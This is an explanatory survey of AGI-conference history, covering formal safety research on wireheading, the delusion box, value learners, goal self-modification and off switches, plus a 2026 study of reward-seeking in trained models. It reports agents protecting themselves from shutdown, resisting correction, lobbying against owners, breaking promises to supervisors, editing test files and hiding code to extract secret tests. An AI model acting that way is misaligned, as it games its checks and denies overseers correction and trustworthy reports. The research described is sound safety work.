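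Ring and Orseau next allowed the environment to rewrite an agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with its box set to 1 collects full reward as long as its code stays intact. They argued that, in a simplified case where the only possible change would turn the agent into a "simpleton" that always received zero reward, the best such agent would behave exactly like one that sought only to survive. They suggested that a goal-seeking agent might protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. An agent whose reward no longer reflected the outside world could therefore still be dangerous to anyone who tried to switch it off.

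Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an AGI. Their argument supports the narrower claim that such an agent would not deceive itself. Its utility function does not take people into account, and it would have a reason to run any sufficiently informative experiment, no matter how harmful.

The LessWrong entry *Delusion Box* credits Yudkowsky with arguing, before the delusion box was proposed, that AIXI would seize control of its reward channel. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard addressed this problem by defining the utility function on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard thought an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

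### Dewey's value learners

Dewey began with the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction that a machine more intelligent than humans would repeatedly improve itself. Humanity's future would then depend on the machine's goals. People who train an agent by reward want it to do something, such as cure a disease, and use the reward to tell it how well it is doing. But the agent's goal is to get the reward, so it will stop trying to cure the disease if it finds an easier way to get the reward. Dewey concluded that AGIs built on reinforcement learning would often work "at cross-purposes to us".

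He proposed "value learners" instead. A value learner doesn't know which utility function is the right one, and treats its experience as evidence about that. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(h | g, a) × [ Σ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

Here g is the record of everything the agent has done and observed so far, and h is one possible complete record, up to the last step it plans for. P(h | g, a) is the probability that events follow h if the agent takes action a now. U is a candidate utility function, and U(h) is the value it assigns to h. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given the evidence in h. The inner sum covers every candidate utility function, and the outer sum covers every possible complete record.

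The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the formula with a drone that could take a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. The drone assigns a 60% probability to the utility function "deliver to the office" and 40% to "deliver to the house". A correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The drone can fly straight to the office or phone first, which delays lunch and lowers the value of a correct delivery to 0.9.

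- Flying straight to the office is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.
- Phoning is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.9, because the drone will know the right address whichever answer it gets.

So the drone phones. It has a reason to find out what its owner wants, even though nobody rewards it for asking.

Dewey's formula leaves the designers with the difficult task of supplying P(U | h). They have to choose a prior, meaning a probability for each utility function before any evidence, and a rule for what counts as evidence. If the prior gives zero probability to what people value, the agent can never learn it. A bad rule for evidence brings wireheading back. Suppose the drone could instantly write "take it home" into its own call log, and its rule treated every entry as something the owner had said. Faking the entry and flying to the house would then be worth 1, more than making an honest call.

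### Agents that can change their own goals

An agent might also rewrite the goal itself. Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter, working at the Australian National University, examined this case at AGI-16 in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Omohundro had argued that an intelligent system will protect its goals, and the four researchers wanted to know exactly when that is true.

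Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future. Suppose it has an 80% chance of winning if it keeps its utility function, but only 10% if it replaces it, because its later self won't care about chess.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Who it expects to choose its later moves | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of changing it |
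|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present self | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Its changed self | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it doesn't account for how the change will affect its play, and it might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each result. For the realistic agent, they showed that every later version of it will still choose the best actions by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and the designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification.

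The proof assumes that the agent starts with a perfect plan and knows exactly what each modification would do. It also assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on which modifications it has made. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches. Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one best plan leaves the agent unmodified, but this is also true of the ignorant agent. The AGI-16 result covers all the realistic agent's best plans.

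Everitt and colleagues admitted that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they are defined as pursuing the original goal. The theorem is more useful as a specification. A designer must ensure that the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal. But a realistic agent will defend a badly written goal as firmly as a good one, and will resist designers who try to correct it. It may also wirehead, because the theorem doesn't rule out its hacking the chess program to report false wins.

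### Evidence, trust and off switches

The companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), combined Dewey's idea with ordinary rewards, which the agent treats as evidence about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if the rewards it expects to see match the rewards predicted by its beliefs about the utility function. A rule like this would stop the drone from faking its log, because the drone would then be certain of reading "home" while believing that "home" was only 40% likely. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent under this constraint values actions by the states of the world they lead to, so it gains nothing by corrupting its reward. Their proof covers an agent that acts once, and they left open how to construct a suitable prior.

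At AGI-14 in Quebec City, Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, examined whether an agent can trust its successors. Their paper, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), described an agent that departs from a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. They presented this as one way to pursue an aim they quoted from Goertzel, an AGI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent must accept that whatever the successor proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares showed that this trust would justify approving the successor, but that Löb's theorem prevents an agent from consistently having it if both versions use the same standard logical system.

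Simply assuming that it can trust its later self leads an agent to bad decisions. An agent that must eventually press a button could reason that its later self will either press it or have proved that someone will, and so put off pressing it forever. Fallenstein and Soares offered partial solutions. In the simplest, each version of the agent uses a slightly weaker logic than the one before, so an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times.

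*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) modelled a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, presented at AGI-17 by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), extended the model to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error. They proved that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that its action is good, the average benefit if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of these two cases.

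For example, suppose an action has a 70% chance of a benefit of 10 and a 30% chance of a harm of 20. Acting without asking has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. Asking a human who is right 90% of the time has an expected value of 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7, so the robot asks. If the human is right only half the time, the expected value of asking falls to 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the robot acts without asking. The robot's uncertainty therefore keeps the off switch working only while the robot believes human judgement is reliable enough.

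Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), a longer version of a paper for AGI-20, describes an agent designed to accept corrections whatever it thinks of the people making them. People can upload a new reward function at a terminal, and the agent automatically receives exactly enough extra utility to make up for the change. Holtman proved that the agent always acts as if its current reward function will never be replaced.

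In a simulation, an agent ran a car factory whose owners would eventually decide to stop making petrol cars. Without the compensation, the agent spent resources lobbying to delay the decision, and with enough influence it prevented the decision. With the compensation, it never lobbied. Holtman listed problems that remain, such as an agent that takes the terminal apart for spare parts or builds helpers that have no terminal.

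### Ideal agents and trained networks

The obvious objection to most of this work is that nobody can build the agents it describes. They consider every possible future, and several need unlimited computation. Today's AI systems are trained neural networks, which may have no explicit utility function.

The researchers acknowledged that their models were idealized. Ring and Orseau wrote that only agents too powerful to run on any computer are guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes them useful for studying the limits of real agents. Everitt and colleagues called perfect rationality a "limit point" that systems may approach as they become more intelligent. Fallenstein and Soares conceded that reasoning about the world by formal proof was unrealistic, but pointed out that almost the same paradox about procrastination had arisen in a system using probabilities.

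These replies justify the method only if real systems approach the ideal. Wang would not accept even that, because he defines intelligence by limited knowledge and resources. Training a system by reward also doesn't necessarily make it want reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and a network can score well through useful habits without representing the reward. Ring and Orseau assumed an agent that pursues reward, so their argument can't show that training will produce one, which has to be tested by experiment.

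### Reward-seeking in trained models

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, reported the most direct test so far in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. A model directed at the grader's reward and one directed at its developers' intent act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so good behaviour alone can't show which kind a model is. The difference between the two models is Dewey's distinction between the reward and the designer's aim.

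To test whether a model was following the grader's preferences or the users', the team trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies wrote in the style their documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preferences. The documents had to give the grader and users opposing preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, the models tended to assume that everyone else shared it.

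The team applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The preference for the grader grew over the run. The results changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and did not mention the grader.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if those preferences were swapped. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

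Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the files that tested their code. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, up from 33, but only 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, up from 2.

Højmark and colleagues review related behaviour that other developers have found. Anthropic detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was internally tracking a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed that internal signal in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract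 information about a task's secret tests. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up.

The models that edited their test files come closest to the delusion box, since they changed the measurement and left the task undone. The o3 results also answer part of the objection about trained networks, because they show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader without anyone designing it that way. However, the increase was clear on short programming problems but weaker and less certain on some longer ones. It also comes from a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed the models in ways the team didn't intend.

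The trained models also differ from the ideal agents. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent has to discover the box first, but once it is confident enough that the box exists, it calculates that controlling its input is the best plan and switches to it completely. The trained models gradually picked up a tendency that varied from task to task. Højmark and colleagues expect that an extreme reward-seeker might try to take over the reward process, but they did not test whether a model would defend its reward against people trying to change it, as the survival agent would.

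## The community and mainstream AI, from the margin to AGI-26

The people who wrote about delusion boxes and off switches worked on the margins of AI research. Shane Legg later recalled that in the 2000s other researchers considered anyone who talked about general AI eccentric at best.

The conference still had contacts in the mainstream. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American scholarly society for the field, was an early sponsor. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gave a keynote in Lugano in 2010. Google hosted AGI-11, and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio gave a keynote at AGI-14. *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (Invezz, 2026) also lists Peter Norvig, whom Yudkowsky ranked above the average attendee in 2008, as a past speaker. A keynote proves that the speaker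 was willing to come, but not that the conference changed their research.

The community's best-documented influence on mainstream AI came through Legg. After working for Goertzel and writing his thesis under Hutter, he moved to University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 and met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual summit. Google bought the company in 2014. A year later, DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* that one learning algorithm could master dozens of Atari games. They described this as a step towards general AI and cited Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

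Most of the field adopted the term "AGI" but not the community's system designs. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, reviewed nine definitions of the term and proposed rating a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Their scheme does not draw on NARS, LIDA or Goertzel's OpenCog. Large language models also developed separately from these designs, out of research on machine translation and text prediction.

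### What attendees expected

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09 and published the results in 2011 as *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* They asked when AI would reach several milestones, including passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. For each one, participants gave the years by which they thought AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it.

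Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 111 people at AGI-12 and its companion conference on risks a similar question, and 72 replied. The question was about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming science continued without major disruption.

| Survey | Milestone | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
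| AGI-09, 21 people | Passes the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-12, 72 people | Does most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |

Müller and Bostrom also surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Among the 29 who replied, the median year for the 50% chance was 2050, ten years later than the AGI group's. Both AGI samples were small, and people who attend a conference on AGI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues.

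The AGI-09 median for the Turing test was too late. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that after five-minute text conversations, people picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time. The professions milestone is harder to judge. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Neither test covers most human professions, but with fourteen years left, the median date of 2040 now looks like a cautious estimate.

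The attendees predicted the method less accurately. A strong majority at AGI-09 thought designs integrating several techniques were more likely to be critical to human-level AI than any narrow technique, and Goertzel still thinks so.

### OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel's current system, Hyperon, is a redesign of OpenCog, his earlier open-source project. Its central component is a shared memory called the Atomspace, which Goertzel, Bogdanov, Duncan and colleagues described in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023). The Atomspace is a "metagraph", a graph in which a link can join any number of nodes, rather than just two, and can also point to other links. To store "Ann believes that Bob owns the car", the system can connect Bob to the car with an "owns" link, then connect Ann to that link with a "believes" link.

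Hyperon's main addition is a programming language called MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. A MeTTa program works largely by matching patterns. For example, the memory might hold "Rosa is a parent of Ann" and "Ann is a parent of Lee", along with a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The interpreter searches for entries that fit the rule, finds these two, and derives that Rosa is Lee's grandparent.

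The Atomspace stores the rule in the same form as the facts, so another program can find it and rewrite it. In *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021), Goertzel therefore described MeTTa as the language Hyperon would use to represent its own learning algorithms as well as its knowledge. A system built this way could in principle improve its own reasoning methods, the ability that worried Omohundro and Yudkowsky.

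Most knowledge is less certain than family relationships. For this, Goertzel's group developed Probabilistic Logic Networks, a method of inference that it used in OpenCog. Its basic rule for chaining two beliefs, "A is usually B" and "B is usually C", is

P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) + (1 − P(B | A)) × P(C | not B)

Here P(C | A) is the probability that something is C, given that it is A. Suppose 80% of a pharmacy's parcels are fragile, and 90% of all fragile parcels need padding, compared with 15% of other parcels. The rule gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75, so about three quarters of the pharmacy's parcels should need padding. This assumes the pharmacy's fragile parcels need padding as often as everyone else's. As in NARS, each belief also has a second number for the amount of evidence behind it.

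Neural networks connect to the system through what Goertzel calls a Neural Space. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes software that would translate automatically between ordinary language and MeTTa. If someone asked in English who Lee's grandparents were, a language model could turn the question into a MeTTa query, and the Atomspace would find the answer by inference. The reasoning system could also query the language model when it needs information the model is likely to have. Goertzel also suggested using logical inference to guide the retraining of a language model.

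The translation step is a weak point in this plan. If the language model misinterprets a question, the reasoning system will answer the wrong question, even if its logic is sound. If the model invents a fact, the system may draw further false conclusions from it. The weights on beliefs could limit the damage, but only if the system can identify which of the model's answers are unreliable.

Newer work would also change how the networks learn. Developers normally train a language model first, then leave its connections fixed while people use it. *ActPC-Geom* (2025) instead proposes predictive coding, in which each part of a network continually predicts the signals it will receive and adjusts itself when its predictions are wrong. The aim is for the network to keep learning as it runs and to exchange what it learns with Hyperon's symbolic memory.

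These arguments for Hyperon are based on its design. To compare it with language models, researchers would need its scores on the same tests, but the Society's 2026 report gives results only for Astra.

### Are language models enough?

In his 2023 paper, Goertzel argued that many of the practical weaknesses of that year's language models, such as GPT-4, came from their basic architecture, and that gradually improving them would not lead to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. He regarded them as especially good at recognising and recombining surface patterns in data. He thought they could be an important part of an AGI, but that other components would have to do much of the reasoning.

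Matthew Iklé, the chair of AGI-25, took a similar view before the meeting. "We don't expect AGI to emerge from small tweaks", he told IceNews (*World's leading Artificial General Intelligence conference to be held in Reykjavík*), adding that the organisers were looking for "paradigm shifts".

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with Goertzel's description. This benchmark puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. It comes from ARC Prize, co-founded by François Chollet, a past speaker at the AGI conference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels the model needed fewer actions than the median person tested. Astra also wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. This is close to what Goertzel wanted a separate symbolic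 component to do, but Astra did it without one.

The scores also partly support Goertzel's side. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning between requests. Memory mattered a great deal, as designers of cognitive architectures have long said. But fairly simple software supplied it, and the experiment doesn't show that an AGI needs anything as elaborate as the Atomspace. Nor does it show that Astra can go on learning for months, since saved notes and reasoning leave the model itself unchanged. The claim that language models only handle surface patterns now looks wrong, but whether they lack continual learning is still an open question.

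People connected with the conference disagree about this. In a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that the language models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. At AGI-25, Robert Wray, James Kirk and John Laird, who work on the Soar architecture, presented *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*. They looked for recurring ideas from older architectures in systems built on language models, and used those ideas to predict what the systems still lacked. They treated the older research more as a guide to improving language models than as an alternative to them.

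Sutton, who returned as a keynote speaker in 2025, also doubts that language models will lead to AGI, because he thinks an intelligent system must learn from its own experience. But his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is awkward for Hyperon's designers too, because he argued there that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on researchers' own ideas about how minds work.

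### Reykjavík and San Francisco

Little of the community's research at AGI-25 concerned language models. Reviewers accepted 72 of 179 submissions, according to Springer's description of the proceedings. Only four of the 72 titles listed on dblp's *18th AGI 2025* page mention language models, while twelve mention consciousness.

Papers still covered designs from the first meetings. Several dealt with NARS, which also had its own workshop, and another described a vision system for LIDA. Kyle Fuller and colleagues presented "Resource-Relativized Legg-Hutter Intelligence", whose title reflects Wang's old complaint that Hutter's theory ignores limited computing power. Goertzel was an author of five papers, including one on Hyperon and two on a motivational framework for AGI.

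Five titles in the two volumes refer to safety or alignment, about 7% of the total and close to the share at AGI-11. These papers include a plan for safe superintelligence, a proposal to draw on contemplative traditions, and a method for evaluating the values of language models. Cole Wyeth and Hutter continued the mathematical work on AIXI in "Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence", which extends the agent to a wider class of utility functions. They examined how such an agent should value futures that its theories of the world only partly predict, and whether it should treat the gap as a chance of its own death or as ignorance.

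There was also a three-hour workshop on alignment. Its organiser, Andy Williams, promised in the invitation, *Final Notice* (2025), a model of intelligence in which corrigibility (a system's acceptance of correction), alignment and safety are "built-in geometric properties". The call for contributions, PhilEvents' *Visualizing AI Alignment*, was for three-minute talks followed by a live "coherence diagnosis". This was much looser than the theorems of the 2010s, and three minutes is too short to check such an ambitious claim.

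AGI-26 met at San Francisco State University from 27 to 30 July 2026. According to Springer's description of the proceedings, reviewers accepted 60 of 167 submissions, and a common theme was the search for a "fundamental structure of AGI". The announced speakers included Karl Friston, a neuroscientist known for explaining the brain as a prediction machine; the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models; and Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind. The conference website had a longer list of names under the slogan "The People Who Defined AGI. On One Stage". Several of them, including Bengio, Norvig and Chollet, were past speakers who did not appear in the lineup that Invezz published.

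Invezz also reported a particular focus on keeping advanced systems accountable and beneficial. But none of the 21 topics in the call for papers, the AGI Society's *AGI-26*, is called safety or alignment. The closest is "Broader Implications of AGI". The organisers especially wanted papers on combining neural and symbolic methods, predictive coding, and practical early versions of AGI.

The four announced paper prizes totalled $3,500, and the largest was $1,250 for the best AGI idea. The organisers also scheduled an Investor Day for the last day, two decades after Klein's failed search for investors led to the first workshop.

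### Who pays for the conference

The series earns income from tickets and sponsors, and the Society accepts donations. On its *About* page, the Society lists Bitcoin, Ethereum and Cardano addresses and promises to spend all donations on its stated goals, including the conference and the journal.

Goertzel's SingularityNET plays a large part in running the event. Its foundation hosted the ticket page, *AGI-26 Conference*, and the brochure lists a SingularityNET email address as the contact. SingularityNET raised about $36 million in 2017 by selling a cryptocurrency token. None of this shows how much it contributes to the conference's costs.

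Goertzel therefore chairs the Society's board, runs a company that helps organise its conference, and leads one of the projects that compete for attention there. Other people have overlapping roles. Iklé is the Society's treasurer, co-edited the proceedings in 2025 and 2026, and co-authored the 2023 Hyperon paper. Greg Meredith, another co-author, was announced as a speaker at AGI-26. A $250 student award was called the Hyperon Prize. Two of the topics the organisers especially encouraged, neural-symbolic methods and predictive coding, are central to Hyperon's current research.

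Some overlap is normal in a small field, and the AGI-25 proceedings contain plenty of work on rival designs. The arrangement is still a potential conflict of interest, particularly now that the program includes a day for investors. The Society could reduce it by publishing how it chooses speakers and what each sponsor pays.

### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI released Astra at the start of September 2026 with the slogan quoted in the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "for me personally, I do think we're there". A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and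 that 400,000 more were on the way.

Other experts were doubtful. In Information Age's article *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

The AGI Society published its own assessment on 10 September. The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. It therefore collected the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, drawing partly on a survey presented at AGI-20, and compared each with the public evidence on Astra.

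The tests vary widely. In the Coffee Test, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and in Nilsson's Employment Test, machines have to do the jobs that people are paid for. The Society also included ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. One reader objected that some of the tasks, such as making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, go well beyond what an ordinary human can do. Someone who accepts the objection could call Astra an AGI even if it failed the ten-task test.

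Besides the ARC-AGI-3 results, the Society cited OpenAI's reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which contains research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many fields. The Society concluded that these results are evidence for several proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly tested Astra on others. It also repeated ARC Prize's warning that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove that a system is an AGI.

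The Society was careful to distinguish Astra's results from those of other systems. In the same days OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The Society counted this as evidence about OpenAI's research in general, and warned against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of several systems. It was less strict in its own table, where the entry for Astra is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models, for both Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers cannot explain.

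A comparison like this can show where evidence is missing, but it can't settle whether Astra is an AGI, because the tests are based on different definitions of AGI. Coffee-making matters a great deal if general intelligence includes acting in the physical world but hardly at all if it means cognitive work, and the Society's founders never agreed on which it means.

The Society has since used its home page to invite visitors to sign up for further evaluations. It is also organising local chapters where researchers and practitioners from different fields can meet regularly. Its stated purpose used to be to promote the study of AGI and the design of AGI systems. Its current mission is to "navigate society through the transition to AGI".
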